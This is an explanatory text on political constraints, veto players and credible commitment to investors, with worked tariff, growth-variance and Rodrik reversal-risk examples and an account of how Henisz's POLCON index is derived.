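# Political constraints, credible commitment and the benefits of policy stability

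## Why governments struggle to keep promises to investors

The term "political constraints" refers to how much other actors limit a government's ability to change its policies. These actors may be a legislature, an upper chamber, a coalition partner, a court, a regional government or, in some countries, the voters. A tightly constrained government struggles both to pass new laws and to repeal old ones. Because old laws are hard to repeal, investors who built a factory relying on one are better protected.

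Scholars disagree about whether more credible promises justify making policy harder to change. Critics say that vetoes protect the status quo, the policy that stays in force when a proposed change fails, even when that policy is badly outdated. Defenders reply that this protection makes a government's promises believable. The political scientist George Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, found that the two camps split roughly by discipline, with political scientists mostly wanting a system that can adapt to new conditions and economists mostly wanting one that can commit itself to leaving the rules alone. Haggard and McCubbins, in *Political Institutions and the Determinants of Public Policy*, describe a trade-off between decisiveness, the ability to make policy decisions, and resoluteness, the ability to stick to them. Too little decisiveness leads to gridlock,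 and too little resoluteness leads to instability.

In *Veto Players*, Tsebelis (2002) takes no side on whether policy stability is good. He argues that people who like the status quo will like stability and people who dislike it will want change. In his account, vetoes preserve high deficits in a country used to them, such as Italy, and low deficits in Switzerland or Germany. The economic defence of constraints adds that investors gain from stability itself, even when the policy is only tolerable. In *The Institutional Environment for Economic Growth*, Witold Henisz (2000) explicitly assumes that this gain outweighs the loss of flexibility on average, but he also names German labour-market reform and Brazilian fiscal reform as cases in which checks and balances locked in bad policy.

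### The terms of the dispute

A veto point is an institution that must consent before a policy can change. The United States Senate is one, because no bill becomes law without it. A veto player is a person, party or body that holds a veto point and has its own preferences, such as the Senate's majority party. Tsebelis uses "veto player" for both. The difference matters when the same people hold several veto points. In France, the president must sign government ordinances, but this requirement doesn't block policy when the president and the parliamentary majority come from the same camp. François Mitterrand, a Socialist president facing a right-wing majority, refused to sign, and the majority had to pass the measures as ordinary laws instead, over which he had no veto.

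Sunk investment is spending that the investor cannot recover if conditions worsen. A baker can resell a delivery van, but not the tiles she puts on the walls of a rented shop. Sunk investment gives rise to time inconsistency, which means that the policy that was best to promise is no longer the one the promiser prefers once others have acted on it. For example, a town council might promise free parking to attract shops, but once the shopkeepers have signed ten-year leases, it would rather have the parking fees.

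A government can reassure investors by making a credible commitment, a promise they believe because the government will be unable or unwilling to break it later. For example, a tenant puts in a new kitchen because a court will hold the landlord to a long lease.

Policy volatility is the size and frequency of policy changes that are not responses to changed conditions, as when one government cuts the subsidy for solar panels and the next restores it, although the cost of panels has not changed. Rigidity is the failure to change a policy when changed conditions call for it, as when the subsidy stays at its old level after panels have become cheap. Vetoes tend to reduce volatility and increase rigidity. But as Tsebelis points out, policy is not necessarily unstable in a country with a single veto player. Its government can leave the rules alone for decades, though investors have no guarantee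 that it will.

### A power plant and a promised tariff

Suppose a power plant costs 100 to build. The government promises a tariff, or price for the plant's electricity, that will return 130 to the investor over the plant's life after running costs. If the government cuts the tariff once the plant is built, the return falls to 60. All sums are in today's money, and the investor considers only the average return.

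An owner who receives 60 has lost 40 on the project but will keep the plant running, because closing it would bring in nothing. The government therefore gets its electricity whether or not it keeps its promise. Suppose consumers value that electricity at 150. They gain 20 if the government keeps its promise, 90 if it breaks the promise after construction, and nothing if nobody builds the plant. A government that cares only about its consumers would therefore like to promise 130 and pay 60.

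Some governments resist the temptation to cut the tariff, but the risk of a cut can still deter investors. If an investor puts that risk at 50%, perhaps because an election is due and only one of the two parties would honour the tariff, the expected return is 0.5 × 130 + 0.5 × 60 = 95. This is less than the cost, so nobody builds, and consumers lose even the 20 they would have gained if the government had kept its promise.

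An independent veto holder, such as an upper chamber with a different majority, might block half of the cuts. The chance of a cut then falls to 25%, the expected return rises to 0.75 × 130 + 0.25 × 60 = 112.5, and the investor builds. If the chance of a cut is *p*, the expected return is 130 − 70*p*, which exceeds the cost of 100 when *p* is below 3/7, or about 43%. Consumers are better off by 37.5 on average, even though their government has lost some of its freedom.

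| Chance that the government tries to cut | Expected return without a veto | Expected return if a veto holder blocks half the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 116 (built) | 123 (built) |
| 50% | 95 (not built) | 112.5 (built) |
| 90% | 67 (not built) | 98.5 (not built) |

The veto therefore changes the investor's decision only when the chance of an attempted cut falls in a middle range, between 3/7 and 6/7 with these numbers. Below that range the investor builds even without a veto, and above it a veto holder who stops half of the attempts still leaves too much risk for the investor to build.

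The government could try to offset this risk by promising a higher return. At even odds of a cut, the promised return would have to rise from 130 to 140 for the investor to break even, and consumers would pay the higher price whenever the government kept its promise. According to Henisz, investors respond to changeable policy by demanding higher and quicker returns, spending money on safeguards, choosing a different kind of project, or staying away. He expects the effect to be strongest for large sunk investments that pay back slowly, such as infrastructure and new technology. He adds that where people can win returns through politics, they shift effort from production to lobbying, which the example leaves out.

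The same figures show why the defenders value steadiness. A tariff that returned only 105 but that nobody could cut would get the plant built, while a promise of 130 with even odds of being kept would not. The benefit of the upper chamber depends on its independence. If the governing party controlled it too, the chamber would block nothing and the expected return would stay at 95. The calculation also counts every cut as a broken promise. If the price of fuel halved and a lower tariff became reasonable, a chamber that could not tell justified cuts from broken promises would block half of the justified cuts as well.

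### Why good intentions are not enough

Governments can face this problem even without the conflict that the power plant example might suggest, between a grasping government and an outside owner. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott (1977) assumed a government that shares its citizens' goals and knows exactly what its policies will do. They showed that such a government can still do worse by choosing the best policy at each moment than by following a rule. The result surprised economists because, as Nancy Stokey (2003) stressed in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, it holds even in a society of identical households, with no greedy ruler or conflicting interests.

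Their simplest example is a flood plain. Society would be best off if nobody built houses there, but once houses stand, the best policy is to protect them with costly dams and levees. People know this, so they build, and the army engineers then put up the levees. If the government could have bound itself to refuse protection, nobody would have moved in. The tariff example has the same problem, although there the government lets down people who relied on it rather than rescuing people who should not have. In both cases, people's first decision depends on what they expect the government to do later, and the government takes that decision as given when it acts.

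Kydland and Prescott use a two-period model in which welfare depends on government policy and people's behaviour in both periods. If the government waits until the second period to choose that period's policy, it treats first-period behaviour as fixed, even though people's expectations of the policy may have influenced that behaviour. Waiting gives the best result only if expected policy had no influence on what people did earlier, or if what they did earlier makes no difference to welfare. The argument holds even if people can't predict policy perfectly, as long as they have some idea of how the government will choose.

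Capital taxation is the example closest to investment. Kydland and Prescott's own formal case was a tax credit for investment; the cleaner version, which goes back to work by Stanley Fischer in 1980, appears in the account that the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences published as *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004) when the two won the Nobel prize in economics. A government has to raise an amount *G* per person from a tax at rate θ on capital income *K* and a tax at rate τ on labour income *L*:

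θ*K*(θ) + τ*L*(τ) = *G*

Both capital *K* and labour *L* shrink as the tax on them rises. People decide how much to save in the first period and how much to work in the second. If the government could fix both tax rates in advance, it would set the lower rate on whichever base shrinks more readily. But once the second period arrives, the savings already exist, so taxing capital does no damage, while taxing labour still discourages work. The least harmful policy is then to tax capital income first, at 100% if *G* is large. Savers expect this and save nothing. The capital tax therefore raises nothing, and the labour tax must raise all the revenue, so that τ*L*(τ) = *G*. Both tax rates end up higher than under commitment and everyone is poorer, even though the government was trying to limit the harm to its citizens.

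No real tax system looks quite like that, and the 100% rate is largely a result of the model's simplicity. Kydland and Prescott thought they saw a milder form of the problem in the oil market of their day. Politicians proposed to tax away the "excessive" profits of oil companies and argued, correctly, that the tax could not affect investments already made. Kydland and Prescott conjectured that companies were holding back on new wells because they expected such measures, but did not test this.

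Kydland and Prescott argued that policymakers should follow rules even if they are not "stupid or evil". They wanted the rules to be simple, so that everyone could see a breach, and they suggested institutions that make changing a rule slow and difficult except in emergencies, such as a two-year delay before a new rule takes effect. They also sketched a constitutional argument very close to the case for vetoes. A majority of workers might sensibly choose a constitution that stops them from expropriating the owners of capital, because owners who feel safe save more, and more capital means higher wages.

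### Other routes to credibility

A veto is one way to make a government's promise credible, and reputation is another. Robert Barro and David Gordon, among others, showed that under some conditions a government will resist the temptation to inflate because it wants people to believe it next time. A government can also delegate. Kenneth Rogoff proposed handing monetary policy to an independent central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does, which would make policy more credible and leave some room to react to shocks. A state can also sign an investment treaty that lets foreign investors take a broken promise to an international tribunal. The bluntest device is a fixed rule in law, such as "no flood relief, period", in the wording of the St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion*. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences warns that rules this simple can turn out worse than discretion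 when something unforeseen happens. Vetoes leave the policy open to change but require more people to agree to it. Economists can use formal models to weigh the gains and costs of this arrangement, which Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued transformed the English state's credit after 1688.

### A citizen veto and a citizen initiative

Voters can hold a veto too. A citizen veto lets voters reject a law or proposal but not write one, while a citizen initiative lets them put their own proposal to a vote. Switzerland has both and adopted them separately. According to International IDEA's handbook *Direct Democracy*, the optional referendum of 1874 gave citizens the last word on laws that parliament had passed, and the popular initiative of 1891 let them request a partial revision of the constitution. The *Veto Initiative* page of the Direct Democracy Navigator, a database of such procedures,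 lists "rejective referendum", "optional referendum" and "referendum" among the names scholars use for the citizen veto.

A citizen veto protects investors by making the tariff harder to change, whereas an initiative adds risk by letting voters change it without the government or parliament. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the government cuts the tariff. The plant's expected return is 109, and the investor builds. Now suppose voters gain the power of initiative, and there is a 20% chance that they cut the tariff themselves if the government would have kept its promise. The overall chance of a cut rises to 44%, the expected return falls to 99.2, and the plant is no longer worth building.

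The effect of a referendum therefore depends heavily on who writes the question. Simon Hug (2009), in *Some Thoughts about Referendums, Representative Democracy, and Separation of Powers*, complains that both supporters and opponents of referendums lump the types together, although whoever sets the question can move the result far from what most voters want. Tsebelis reasons that if rich groups can pay people to collect signatures, initiatives may swing the law between extremes. A president who can call a referendum at will poses a different danger because he can use it to bypass the existing veto players, though voters may still refuse, as they refused Charles de Gaulle in 1969.

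A citizen veto avoids these risks because it only lets voters keep existing policy in place. But voters pay electricity bills, so they may welcome a price cut that an upper chamber would have blocked. They protect the investor only when they would rather keep the promise than save money, or when they distrust the government enough to reject the change anyway.

Suppose AI systems draft policy, and citizens can reject the proposals but not write any. Does this veto make policy credible, as an independent upper chamber can, or does it only make policy harder to change?

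## What formal models say a veto gains and costs

In the power plant example, the upper chamber helped through commitment by stopping some governments from breaking a promise. A veto can also help investors through moderation, even when nobody has promised anything. The veto keeps some of a government's worst ideas from taking full effect, but it also holds back some of the best, so results cluster around what happens when the veto holder refuses.

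Commitment and moderation both make policy steadier, but they work under different conditions. Commitment matters when a government will be tempted to break a promise once investors have sunk their money, and it requires a veto holder who would rather keep the promise. Moderation matters when governments vary in competence or honesty, and it requires a tolerable fallback policy. A government that always keeps its word but often blunders gains nothing from commitment but may gain a lot from moderation. The reverse is true of the wise and benevolent government that Kydland and Prescott assumed.

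### How vetoes narrow the choice

Both effects depend on how far vetoes restrict change. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, set out a theory of veto players to compare countries on this point. His main tool is the "winset" of the status quo, the set of policies that could replace the existing one because every veto player prefers them.

Suppose a country taxes company profits at 20%, and each party prefers whichever rate is closer to its own ideal. A party whose ideal is 30% will accept anything between 20% and 40%, and one whose ideal is 40% will accept anything between 20% and 60%. If both are veto players, the winset runs from 20% to 40%. A third veto player whose ideal is 22% will accept only rates between 20% and 24%, so adding it shrinks the winset to that range. If the third player's ideal were 15% instead, it would want a lower rate while the others want a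 higher one, and no change could pass.

The number of veto players matters less than the distance between them. A newcomer with an ideal of 35% would accept anything from 20% to 50%, which includes everything the first two parties could agree on. Tsebelis calls such a player "absorbed". Adding a veto player can never enlarge the winset, and it shrinks it only if the newcomer's preferences lie outside the range the others already span. A coalition of five like-minded parties may therefore constrain policy less than one of two parties that disagree.

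The voting rule also affects how many changes can pass. In a parliament of five equal parties where any three can pass a law, no single party has a veto, and a proposal that fails with one set of three may succeed with another. If three parties form a stable coalition, each becomes a veto player and far fewer changes can pass. Tsebelis points to the European Union, where national governments long decided by unanimity in the Council of Ministers. After the Single European Act of 1987 allowed them to decide by qualified majority, they passed hundreds of laws and completed the single market within five years.

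A small winset also limits the power of whoever writes the proposal. If the winset runs from 20% to 40%, the outcome depends heavily on whether the party that wants 30% or the party that wants 40% makes the take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the winset stops at 24%, neither party can move the rate by more than four points.

Policy can change even when legislation is blocked. In Tsebelis's account, a parliamentary government that cannot change the law may fall, and a presidential system that cannot solve its problems may give way to a military regime. Judges and bureaucrats may also make the policy that the legislature cannot. The owner of a power plant gains little from a tariff law that parliament cannot amend if a regulator can reinterpret it.

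### A model of moderation

The economists Besley and Mueller (2017), in *Institutions, Volatility and Investment*, turned the veto player idea into a small model of economic growth. In their model, the government's policies lead either to a good outcome or to a bad one. The probability of the good outcome is λ, which stands for the government's competence or for its resistance to lobbying. If the government decides alone, average growth is

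λ × good + (1 − λ) × bad

and the variance that policy adds to growth is

λ(1 − λ) × (good − bad)²

Variance measures how widely outcomes spread around their average. Growth also varies for reasons unrelated to policy, but these are the same with or without a veto, so they do not affect the comparison.

Besley and Mueller then add a legislature that can reject the government's policy and impose a default, which they interpret as the status quo. The default lies between the good outcome and the bad one. The legislature imposes it with probability φH when the government's policy would have turned out well, and with probability φL when it would have turned out badly. A perfect legislature would have φH = 0 and φL = 1, while one that cannot tell good policy from bad would have φH = φL.

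The model then replaces each of the two outcomes by its average after the legislature has acted:

new good outcome = (1 − φH) × good + φH × default

new bad outcome = (1 − φL) × bad + φL × default

The gap between these new outcomes is

(1 − φH) × (good − default) + (1 − φL) × (default − bad)

Without a legislature, the gap is the same sum with both φ's set to zero. The default lies between the two outcomes, so neither bracket can be negative, and any positive φ that changes an outcome makes the gap smaller. The variance depends on the square of the gap, so it falls too.

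Average growth can move either way. It changes by

(1 − λ) × φL × (default − bad) − λ × φH × (good − default)

The left-hand term is the gain from avoiding mistakes, and the right-hand term is the loss from blocking policies that would have succeeded. A veto raises average growth if the legislature is good at spotting mistakes, if the government makes many of them, or if the default is close to the good outcome.

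Suppose a good outcome is 4% growth, a bad outcome is −2% and the default is 1%. The government makes the right choice half the time, and the legislature intervenes half the time whatever the government does. The new outcomes are 2.5% and −0.5%. Average growth stays at 1%, while the variance falls from 0.25 × 6² = 9 to 0.25 × 3² = 2.25. The table shows the results for other governments and legislatures.

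| Government and legislature | λ | φH | φL | Average growth without and with a veto | Variance without and with a veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average government, undiscerning legislature | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 9.00 → 2.25 |
| Able government, undiscerning legislature | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.8 → 1.9 | 5.76 → 1.44 |
| Poor government, undiscerning legislature | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.8 → 0.1 | 5.76 → 1.44 |
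| Average government, perfect legislature | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 → 2.5 | 9.00 → 2.25 |
| Average government, legislature that always refuses | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 9.00 → 0 |

So even a legislature with no judgement makes growth steadier. It also makes growth faster if the government is bad enough, but lowers growth by almost a percentage point if the government is able. In *Volatility and Political Institutions* (Besley and Mueller, 2015), the same economists used a model of this kind to interpret the steadier growth of countries with strong executive constraints.

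The result depends heavily on the default. Besley and Mueller say their key assumption is that a veto never leads to anything worse than the government's bad outcome. In practice it can, for example when a legislature rejects a budget, no old budget carries over, and the government cannot pay its staff. Suppose the default is −5%, and the legislature blocks 80% of bad policies and only 20% of good ones. The new outcomes are 2.2% and −4.4%. Average growth falls from 1% to −1.1%, and the variance rises from 9 to 10.89, even though this legislature is quite good at telling good policies from bad ones.

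The calculation above also assumes that the legislature waters down every policy by half, as it might through amendments. If it instead lets half of the policies through untouched and replaces the other half with the default, growth is 4% a quarter of the time, −2% a quarter of the time, and 1% otherwise. The variance is then 4.5, twice the figure in the table. For a very able government, this kind of veto can even increase the variance. With λ = 0.95, growth is nearly always 4% when the government decides alone, and the variance is 1.71. A legislature that replaces half of the government's policies at random raises the variance to 2.68, because growth then also depends on which policies are replaced. So the variance always falls when the legislature dilutes policy, and usually but not always when it accepts or rejects policies whole.

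In Besley and Mueller's model, investors care about variance because firms install capital before they know how the year's policy will turn out, and hire workers afterwards. If firms could adjust their capital freely later, the risk would not matter to them. Since they can't, they install more capital when average growth is high and less when growth is erratic. The total effect of a veto on investment is therefore ambiguous, because the veto may also lower average growth. Besley and Mueller use data on Dutch multinationals to resolve the ambiguity.

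With the values they assume for the economy, their formula implies that a fall in variance has the same effect on a firm's capital as a rise in average growth one quarter as large, when growth is written as a fraction. In the example, variance falls by 6.75 squared percentage points, or 0.000675, which is equivalent to only about 0.017 percentage points of average growth. If the swings were ten times as large, the equivalent would be 1.7 points. Moderation alone therefore gives the firms in the model no strong reason to invest unless policy would otherwise be wildly erratic. Real investors, unlike these firms, may also dislike risk for its own sake.

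### How a small risk of reversal deters investment

The threat of a broken promise has a larger effect because it puts the investor's capital itself at risk. Rodrik (1989), in *Policy Uncertainty and Private Investment in Developing Countries*, studied governments disappointed by how little private investment followed their economic reforms. He asked what return an investor would demand before moving capital into a sector made more profitable by a reform that the government might later reverse.

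Moving capital costs something, because machines are specialised and a firm has to hire and train workers. Leaving again costs something too. If the government reverses the reform and the investor pulls out, he has lost the cost of entry and must also pay the cost of exit. Each year this happens with probability π. The investor does not need to be averse to risk for this to matter. He will move only if the yearly return after the reform is at least

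return elsewhere + yearly equivalent of the entry cost + π × (entry cost + exit cost)

The last term works like a tax on investment. Rodrik supposes that entry and exit costs total three-quarters of the capital. A 10% yearly risk of reversal is then equivalent to a tax of 7.5 percentage points on the return, and a 20% risk to a 15-point tax. He notes that 7.5 points is two to three times a reasonable real interest rate.

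A good reform can therefore reduce investment. Suppose the old policy was bad but certain to last, and the reform raises the return by 10 percentage points but might be reversed. The reform makes investment less attractive if the yearly risk of reversal is above 0.10 / 0.75, or 13.3%.

The risk of reversal matters even when the reversal would be too small to make investors leave, though the calculation is different. If a reform has a 10% chance of collapsing each year and the discount rate is 2.5%, investors demand compensation for 80% of the old distortion. The figure is this high because the model assumes that a collapsed reform never returns.

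Rodrik admits that his examples are somewhat contrived, because they treat the old policy as perfectly safe. When a government is running out of foreign reserves and inflation is climbing, a well-designed reform is likely to reduce uncertainty. His argument applies best to measures such as trade liberalisation, which often replace a distorted but durable policy with a better but less durable one. He adds that investors who expect a reform to fail hold back, which makes failure more likely.

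Later economists have used the same idea to explain why researchers found no statistically significant effect on investment after the United States cut taxes on dividends and capital gains in 2003. In *Capital Tax Reforms with Policy Uncertainty*, Ábrahám, Brendler and Cárceles‐Poveda built a model in which Congress may repeal such a cut in any period, and showed that this uncertainty is enough to account for the missing effect. This doesn't prove that repeal risk was the cause, since other explanations could also fit.

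In Rodrik's main example, a veto that halved the yearly risk of reversal from 20% to 10% would be worth 7.5 points of return to the investor. This is hundreds of times the benefit of moderation in the growth example, but the two are not directly comparable, since Rodrik's investor stands to lose three-quarters of his capital. The veto would also allow the 10-point reform to succeed, which it fails to do at a risk of 20%. But until a reform passes, a veto protects the old policy, and Rodrik observes that bad policies can be very durable even without a veto.

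### Rules that bend under pressure

The upper chamber in the power plant example blocked justified cuts as often as broken promises. A supermajority rule, which requires more than a simple majority to make a change, can do better. Dal Bó (2006) showed how in *Committees with supermajority voting yield commitment with flexibility*, using monetary policy as his main case.

In Dal Bó's model, the public first forms its expectations of inflation. Then a shock hits the economy, and a large committee, drawn at random from the population, votes on what to do. A single policymaker would be tempted to surprise the public with higher inflation, and the public would expect this. Dal Bó found that a committee of ordinary people can behave like Rogoff's inflation-averse central banker if the voting procedure and the size of the required majority are right.

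Suppose that in a normal year 55% of the members would like some surprise inflation. Under simple majority rule they get it, and the public learns to expect inflation. A two-thirds rule blocks them, so the promise of low inflation holds. In a deep recession, 80% of the members want a looser policy, and the change passes under either rule. The two-thirds rule can block a broken promise and still allow a justified change because more members support looser policy in a real emergency than in a normal year.

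The two-thirds rule still blocks some justified changes. In a mild recession, 60% of the members might want to loosen policy for good reasons but lack the votes. A lower threshold would let them act, but it would leave a smaller margin above the 55% who want to inflate in normal times. The best threshold depends on how strong the temptation to inflate is and how often serious shocks occur. In an earlier version, *Supermajority voting rules* (2002), Dal Bó extended the argument to capital taxation and patents. He also showed that if people choose the voting rule in advance by simple majority, they adopt the supermajority that the median voter prefers. He offered this as a reason most constitutions require a supermajority to amend them.

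Government borrowing raises a similar problem, because a governing party that may lose the next election has an incentive to borrow for the spending it likes and leave the debt to its successor. Arawatari and Ono (2026), in *Optimal Supermajority Threshold for Suspending Fiscal Rules*, modelled a spending limit that parliament can suspend by vote. They found that suspension should require more than a simple majority, since the governing party usually has that already.

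*Committees as Substitutes for Commitment* (Riboni 2010) models a committee whose members have different preferences. One member sets the agenda, and whatever the committee agrees today becomes the default for its next meeting. In this model, a policymaker who could not keep a promise on his own can keep it by joining the committee, even if he retains strong control over its agenda.

Roughly, the other members are careful because the policy they agree to becomes next year's default. Suppose inflation is at 2% and the chairman proposes 5%. A member who would enjoy a short boom may still refuse, because next year's bargaining would start from 5%, with a chairman who may want more. If the default went back to 2% every year, agreeing once would be much less risky. The members must also differ in what they want, because if they all shared the chairman's preferences, nobody would object to his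 next proposal either.

The same caution can stop a committee from making changes it needs. In *The Dynamic (In)efficiency of Monetary Policy by Committee* (2007), Riboni and Francisco Ruge-Murcia modelled members who disagree in some circumstances and worry about the future. Such members keep the interest rate they last agreed on, even when a change would be better for them overall. This fits the fact that actual interest rates most often stay the same.

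The disagreement that Riboni's argument depends on may be scarce in practice. In *Elements of Optimal Monetary Policy Committee Design*, a review of this research for the International Monetary Fund, Vandenbussche (2006) concluded that a committee's benefit depends on how serious the time inconsistency is, how strong political pressures are, and how far preferences differ across the political spectrum. Most empirical studies cover the United States and tend to find little difference between its policymakers. Vandenbussche was not surprised, because appointments to the Federal Reserve's board need support from both parties in practice. He suspected that committee design matters more in countries with weaker institutions, where central banks start with less credibility.

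Committees are also vulnerable to a clever agenda setter. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, modelled a legislature in which one person makes every proposal and can make another after each vote. She ends up with her favourite policy whatever the initial default, even though the voters foresee what she will do and she cannot commit to future proposals. The result requires that she can always find a change that both she and enough voters prefer, as she can when there are many ways to divide a budget. When the policy is a single number, such as an interest rate, she may run out of such changes.

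The result does not hold where a veto player can block a change alone, because that player can keep the status quo by rejecting every proposal. Members of a majority-rule committee lack this protection, because the agenda setter can put together a majority without them. Investors who rely on a committee to protect a policy should therefore ask who makes its proposals and whether any member who wants to keep the policy can block a change alone.

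### The price of consent

A government that faces a veto can try to buy the veto player's agreement. In *Political Structure and Economic Policy* (2000), Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins treat this as a general drawback of dividing power. They consider two ways democracies fail to provide public goods. Some cannot decide on a policy or stick to one, and some give interest groups too much influence.

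The trade-off between decisiveness and resoluteness comes from this work. According to Haggard and McCubbins, it depends on the "effective number of vetoes", which combines the number of actors who hold a veto with the conflict of interest between them. For three institutions, the effective number is close to one if they answer to the same party and win or lose elections together, and close to three if their fates are independent. As the number rises, policy becomes harder to change and easier to commit to. Tsebelis reaches much the same conclusion with a geometric argument about absorbed veto players.

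Cox and McCubbins add another trade-off. Each veto player can demand something in return for its consent, such as a road in its region or a tax break for its supporters. With more effective vetoes, even policies meant to benefit everyone tend to include favours for particular groups. In their view, such favours are not always harmful. They may be the cheapest way to get a worthwhile change past many veto players, and even a project that benefits the whole economy, such as a port, has to be built in a particular district.

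This trade, however, weakens the protection a veto gives an investor. In the power plant example, a broken promise was worth an extra 70 to consumers, so a government that cares only about them would pay up to 70 for permission to cut the tariff. If the upper chamber will drop its objection in exchange for a project that costs 30, the investor has no protection and the public also pays for the project. The veto makes the promise credible only if the chamber's price is above 70 or it values its reputation too much to sell.

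*Mechanisms for the Control of Fiscal Deficits* examines the same difficulty in a model where a government needs a supermajority in parliament to run a deficit. Under certain conditions, this rule is better for the public than either a strict ban on deficits or no rule at all. If the governing majority is small, bargaining with the opposition can improve the outcome further. But if the majority is large, bargaining skews spending and may leave the public worse off, in cases where having no rule might have given the best possible result. In the model, the supermajority threshold can be adjusted to prevent bargaining when it would do harm.

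### The cost of waiting

Vetoes also delay changes that nearly everyone would eventually accept. A simple illustration, which does not come from any of these models, shows how the cost of delay grows. Suppose the ideal level of some policy moves by *d* each year, and the government can revise the policy only once every *T* years. Each revision brings the policy back to its ideal level. After *t* years the gap between policy and ideal is *dt*, and the average of the squared gap over the whole period is

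(1/*T*) × ∫₀ᵀ *d*²*t*² d*t* = *d*²*T*²/3

Squaring the gap makes one large error count more than several small ones, which is reasonable if people can adapt to a slightly outdated policy but not to an absurd one.

Suppose the right subsidy for a solar panel falls by 2 a year as panels become cheaper. If the government resets the subsidy to the right level every three years, the average squared gap between the actual and right subsidy is 4 × 9 / 3 = 12. If vetoes stretch the wait to six years, it rises to 48. It is also 48 if the wait stays at three years but the right subsidy falls by 4 a year. Doubling the speed of change therefore quadruples the average squared gap for a fixed delay, so the same veto can do much more harm in an industry that changes quickly than in one that changes slowly.

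A veto can be worth this delay if it reduces volatility enough. A government without a veto might revise the subsidy every year but add an arbitrary error each time, perhaps to please whichever group lobbied hardest. Its average squared gap is *d*²/3 plus the variance of these errors. With *d* = 2, the three-year wait is better only if the variance is above 12 − 1.33 = 10.67, which means errors of about 3.3 in a typical year. This threshold for the typical error rises in proportion to how fast the world changes, so with *d* = 4 it is about 6.5.

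The formula assumes that the ideal moves steadily in one direction. If it moved up and down at random, some of the movements would cancel out, and doubling the wait would only double the average squared gap. Steady movement is also easier to foresee, so the government could write it into the law. A subsidy that automatically falls by 2 a year would need no revision, and investors could plan around it. Delay therefore does the most harm when change is fast and lasting but hard to predict.

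Some researchers argue that more veto players don't necessarily make policy less adaptable. *Veto Players Intertemporal Interactions and Policy Adaptability* distinguishes between a policy that stays the same and one that cannot respond to new circumstances. Its companion paper, *Veto Players and Policy Trade Offs*, notes that scholars generally expect fewer veto players to make necessary adjustments easier. That expectation makes sense if each vote is a separate event, but politicians deal with one another repeatedly. A party may accept a change it dislikes this year because it will need the other side's consent next year. In a cooperative political system, veto players could therefore keep the rules stable in ordinary times and still change them when necessary.

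The researchers support the argument with a simple model and some comparisons between countries, and they suggest that having more veto players might even encourage parties to give way now in return for later concessions. Whether parties do so depends largely on whether they expect to be around long enough to receive those concessions. A coalition partner that expects to lose all its seats at the next election has little reason to give way.

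## How political constraints are measured

To test these models on real countries, researchers need a numerical measure of how constrained each government is, and three are in common use. Witold Henisz's POLCON index comes from a model that places veto players on a line, much like Tsebelis's. CHECKS, which economists devised at the World Bank, counts veto players. XCONST, short for executive constraints, is a seven-point rating in the Polity dataset, based on experts' judgments of how far other bodies limit a country's executive.

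### Deriving POLCON from random positions

A winset is easy to calculate when everyone knows what the veto players want. Nobody has that information for 150 countries over several decades, so Henisz starts from ignorance. He places policy on a line from 0 to 1 and treats the status quo and each actor's favourite policy as random points on it, with every point equally likely. An actor accepts any change that brings policy closer to its favourite. The score is then

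political constraints = 1 − expected range of policies that every actor prefers to the status quo

Three random points on a policy line from 0 to 1 fall, on average, at 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. For a system with an executive and a legislature, Henisz places these two actors and the status quo at those points and considers all six possible orders.

| At 1/4 | At 1/2 | At 3/4 | Policies both prefer to the status quo | Constraint |
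|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive | Status quo | Legislature | None | 1 |
| Legislature | Status quo | Executive | None | 1 |
| Status quo | Executive | Legislature | 1/4 to 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Status quo | Legislature | Executive | 1/4 to 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Executive | Legislature | Status quo | 1/4 to 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Legislature | Executive | Status quo | 1/4 to 3/4 | 1/2 |

Nothing can pass when the status quo lies between the two actors, as in the earlier example of company taxes. When the status quo lies at one end, the nearer actor limits how far policy can move. For example, if the status quo is at 1/4, an actor at 1/2 accepts anything up to 3/4. The average of the six constraints is (1 + 1 + ½ + ½ + ½ + ½) / 6 = 2/3.

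Deadlock occurs in only two of the six orderings, so a score of 2/3 does not mean that two-thirds of proposals fail. Henisz simplifies the calculation by using average positions, but this changes the score only slightly. Averaging over every possible set of random positions gives about 0.71.

The same reasoning works for more actors. If there are *n* of them, they can all agree on a change only when the status quo lies at one end of the row, which happens with probability 2/(*n* + 1). The actor nearest the status quo then accepts a range of 2/(*n* + 2), and the others accept at least as much. The score is therefore

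1 − 4 / ((*n* + 1)(*n* + 2))

| Independent actors | Chance that they can agree on a change | Range of changes if they can | Score | Gain from the last actor added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 = 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 2/5 | 4/5 = 0.80 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 2/5 | 1/3 | 13/15 = 0.87 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 1/3 | 2/7 | 19/21 = 0.90 | 0.04 |

Each extra veto adds less than the one before, because the status quo is already likely to be stuck between the existing actors.

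Part of the large first gain comes from a choice Henisz made. The formula gives a single actor a score of 1/3, since even a dictator wants only changes that bring policy closer to his favourite. Henisz sets this score to 0 instead, reasoning that an unchecked executive always gets the policy it wants, so investors have to fear that it will change its mind or be replaced by someone with very different views. This is sensible, but it means that half of the jump from 0 to 2/3 comes from an assumption about dictators and half from the bargaining model.

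### Adjusting for party control

A legislature is not much of a check if the president's loyal followers fill it. Henisz therefore adjusts the score for who controls each chamber and how many parties share its seats. He measures fragmentation as the probability that two legislators picked at random belong to different parties. If party *i* holds *nᵢ* of the *N* seats, this is

fragmentation = 1 − Σ *nᵢ*(*nᵢ* − 1) / (*N*(*N* − 1))

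The adjusted score lies between a floor, which is the score the country would get if the chamber did not exist, and a ceiling, which is the score with a fully independent chamber. If the executive's party or coalition controls the chamber, the score is

floor + fragmentation × (ceiling − floor)

and if the opposition controls it, the score is

floor + (1 − fragmentation) × (ceiling − floor)

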